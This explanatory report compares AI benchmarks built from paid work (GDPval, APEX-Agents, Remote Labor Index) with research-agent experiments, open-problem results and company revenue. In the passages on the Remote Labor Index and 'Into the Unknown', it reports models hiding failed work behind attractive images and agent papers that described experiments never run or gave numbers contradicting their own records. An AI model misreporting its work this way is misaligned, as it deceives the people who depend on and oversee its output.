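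The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace the human graders of the Remote Labor Index. It adjusted the judge until, like the human graders, the judge accepted about 3% of the work of four earlier models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human graders, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human graders did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means perfect agreement.

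### Tests built from paid work

Three recent benchmarks try to measure economically useful work directly. The table combines Brand and Burnham's February 2026 review with later scores. The later APEX-Agents score comes from the *APEX Benchmarks* page by Mercor, which makes the test. The later Remote Labor Index score is Anthropic's figure for Claude Fable 5.2, as reported in Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026).

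| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 from 44 occupations | 480 from investment banking, consulting and corporate law | 240 freelance projects, mostly design, video, audio and 3D work |
| Origin | Experts wrote them | Professionals wrote them | Clients had paid freelancers to do them |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Grading | Experts compare AI's work with a professional's | An AI model checks the work against a list of facts | Experts decide whether a client would accept it in place of the freelancer's |
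| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |
| Later top score | – | 75.5% (version 1.1 of the test) | 41.3% (November 2026) |

On GDPval, experts preferred the AI's work to the professional's in 60% of comparisons and called 14% a tie, so the professional won 26%. Measured against a single professional, this was already a superhuman score in February. In the same month, the best AI system on the Remote Labor Index produced acceptable work for 4% of projects. GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, though it used less reasoning effort on the Remote Labor Index. Either test alone would have given a badly misleading picture of how much paid work AI could do.

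The difference comes partly from the kind of work. GDPval tasks are mostly research and writing, while many of the freelance projects require animations or 3D objects made with professional software. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that when the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI launched the index, nearly half of the failures involved poor quality and over a third involved incomplete work, such as videos that stopped early. Later models sometimes hid their failures. When asked to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen.

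Changes in the agents' set-up explain some of the later rise. The first agents had one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. By the time Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI system to criticize its drafts. But set-up can't explain everything, because models with similar access still scored very differently. Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8, although it also had three times the budget per project. In the November figures, Fable 5.2's 41.3% is about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 (21.3%) or GPT-6 Astra (20.8%).

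These scores also don't measure the share of jobs that AI could take over. The index covers only 23 of the 64 categories on the freelance platform Upwork and leaves out work that involves talking with the client. In all three benchmarks, the AI system gets one set of instructions and hands in one result. Brand and Burnham point out that real workers have repeated conversations to find out what others want, and have to consider a company's policies and plans. They expect that even if AI systems reached near-perfect scores, people would mostly shift from doing tasks to delegating and checking them, as has happened in programming.

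Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for an employee. Both results can be true because partly correct work earns partial credit even though it often isn't useful. For example, a chart with the right colors and labels but the wrong numbers may meet two thirds of the criteria, but nobody could publish it. One small research organization is a narrow sample of the economy, and its work is probably harder than most office work.

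### The "growing chasm"

A computer can check thousands of programs or exact answers an hour, so tasks that produce them are easy to test and train on. A computer can check much less of the work of choosing a research question, or of realizing after a month that a project has failed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on these two kinds of task.

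They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They disagree with people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and with people who want to keep existing institutions as they are. They think the speed at which people and organizations change will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will. AI may find new drugs faster, for example, but clinical trials will still take years unless someone reforms them. This argument doesn't depend on the chasm, because trials would take just as long if AI were equally good at both kinds of task.

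As evidence of the chasm, they cite an experiment they ran with a larger team. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished AI papers to agents built on Claude Opus 4.8, one question to each agent. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and further computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

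The way the agents worked may explain the low scores. According to the logs, both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with over half of their budget for model use unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out serious flaws, many of which the human graders later raised too, the agents added caveats and carried on. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But the scores were so low that bias alone is unlikely to explain them.

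In a larger study covering other sciences, *Into the Unknown* (Welleck 2026), scientists at US national laboratories proposed follow-ups to published papers and listed conditions that any good attempt had to meet. Nine AI agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 met all the conditions. Requiring every condition is strict, and some scientists' first drafts might fail too. More worryingly, 114 papers failed an integrity check, most often because they described work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

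Agents can also fall short when results are easy to check. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The agents could measure their progress and ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, but they lacked a good enough idea, and their best methods achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement.

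Agents have also succeeded at messy work when the goal was clear. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it published in Apple's App Store. It needed help once, because it couldn't find some login details it had stored.

These studies show a gap but not whether it is growing, since that would take at least two measurements of each kind of task. The Remote Labor Index offers a rough comparison, because people have to judge its projects. Its top score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, an increase of 3.3 in log-odds. The top score on FrontierMath, which a computer can grade, rose from 40.7% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. That is an increase of 3.1 in nine months, though some of it came from corrections to the test. This suggests that AI is improving at a broadly similar pace on work that needs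 human judges. But the index's freelance projects come with a clear brief, so AI's performance on open-ended research may still be falling further behind. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with newer models, which would help to settle whether the gap is growing.

### Problems with no answer key

The most impressive evidence for general ability comes from outside the benchmarks. AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports solutions to two open problems in the physics of black holes. These problems had no known answers that could have leaked into the training data or that a developer could have tuned a model to match. The results also show that skill at test problems carried over to research in the same fields.

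Open problems are less helpful for judging whether the tests cover real work. An open problem in mathematics has a precise statement, and other people or a computer can check a proposed proof, so even without an answer key it is closer to a benchmark question than to running a project. Success on open problems is also weak evidence of reliability. The OpenAI model behind October's 722 manuscripts solved or made progress on about 9% of the problems it tried. A hospital or bank that delegates its daily work to AI can't ignore the failures the way mathematicians can.

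### Revenue as evidence

AI companies' revenue is a different kind of evidence, because customers decide for themselves what is worth paying for. Even the optimistic forecasters in the AI Digest survey gave a median forecast of $16 billion for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, about half the actual $30.4 billion. Annualized revenue is what a year's revenue would be at the current rate.

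Part of the error came from an outdated starting point. The survey gave the companies' current revenue as $4.7 billion, based on an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but Epoch AI estimates that the total had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have produced about $22 billion, so the old figure explains roughly 40% of the miss. The rest came from revenue growing about 4.8-fold in one year, which hardly anyone expected.

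Revenue on this scale is hard to explain if high scores come mostly from leaks and tuning. Customers bring their own tasks, which no developer has seen, and many would stop paying if the models failed at them. But total revenue doesn't measure how many kinds of work AI does well. Sales could grow this fast because of programming alone, where results are easy to check. Hong and colleagues think that AI's wider economic impact is growing more slowly than the number of benchmarks on which it beats people.

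Revenue is also poor evidence that AI is superhuman at any of this work. A company may pay for a system that writes worse reports than its best analyst if each report costs a dollar and arrives in a minute. Spreadsheet programs earn billions of dollars without having general ability.
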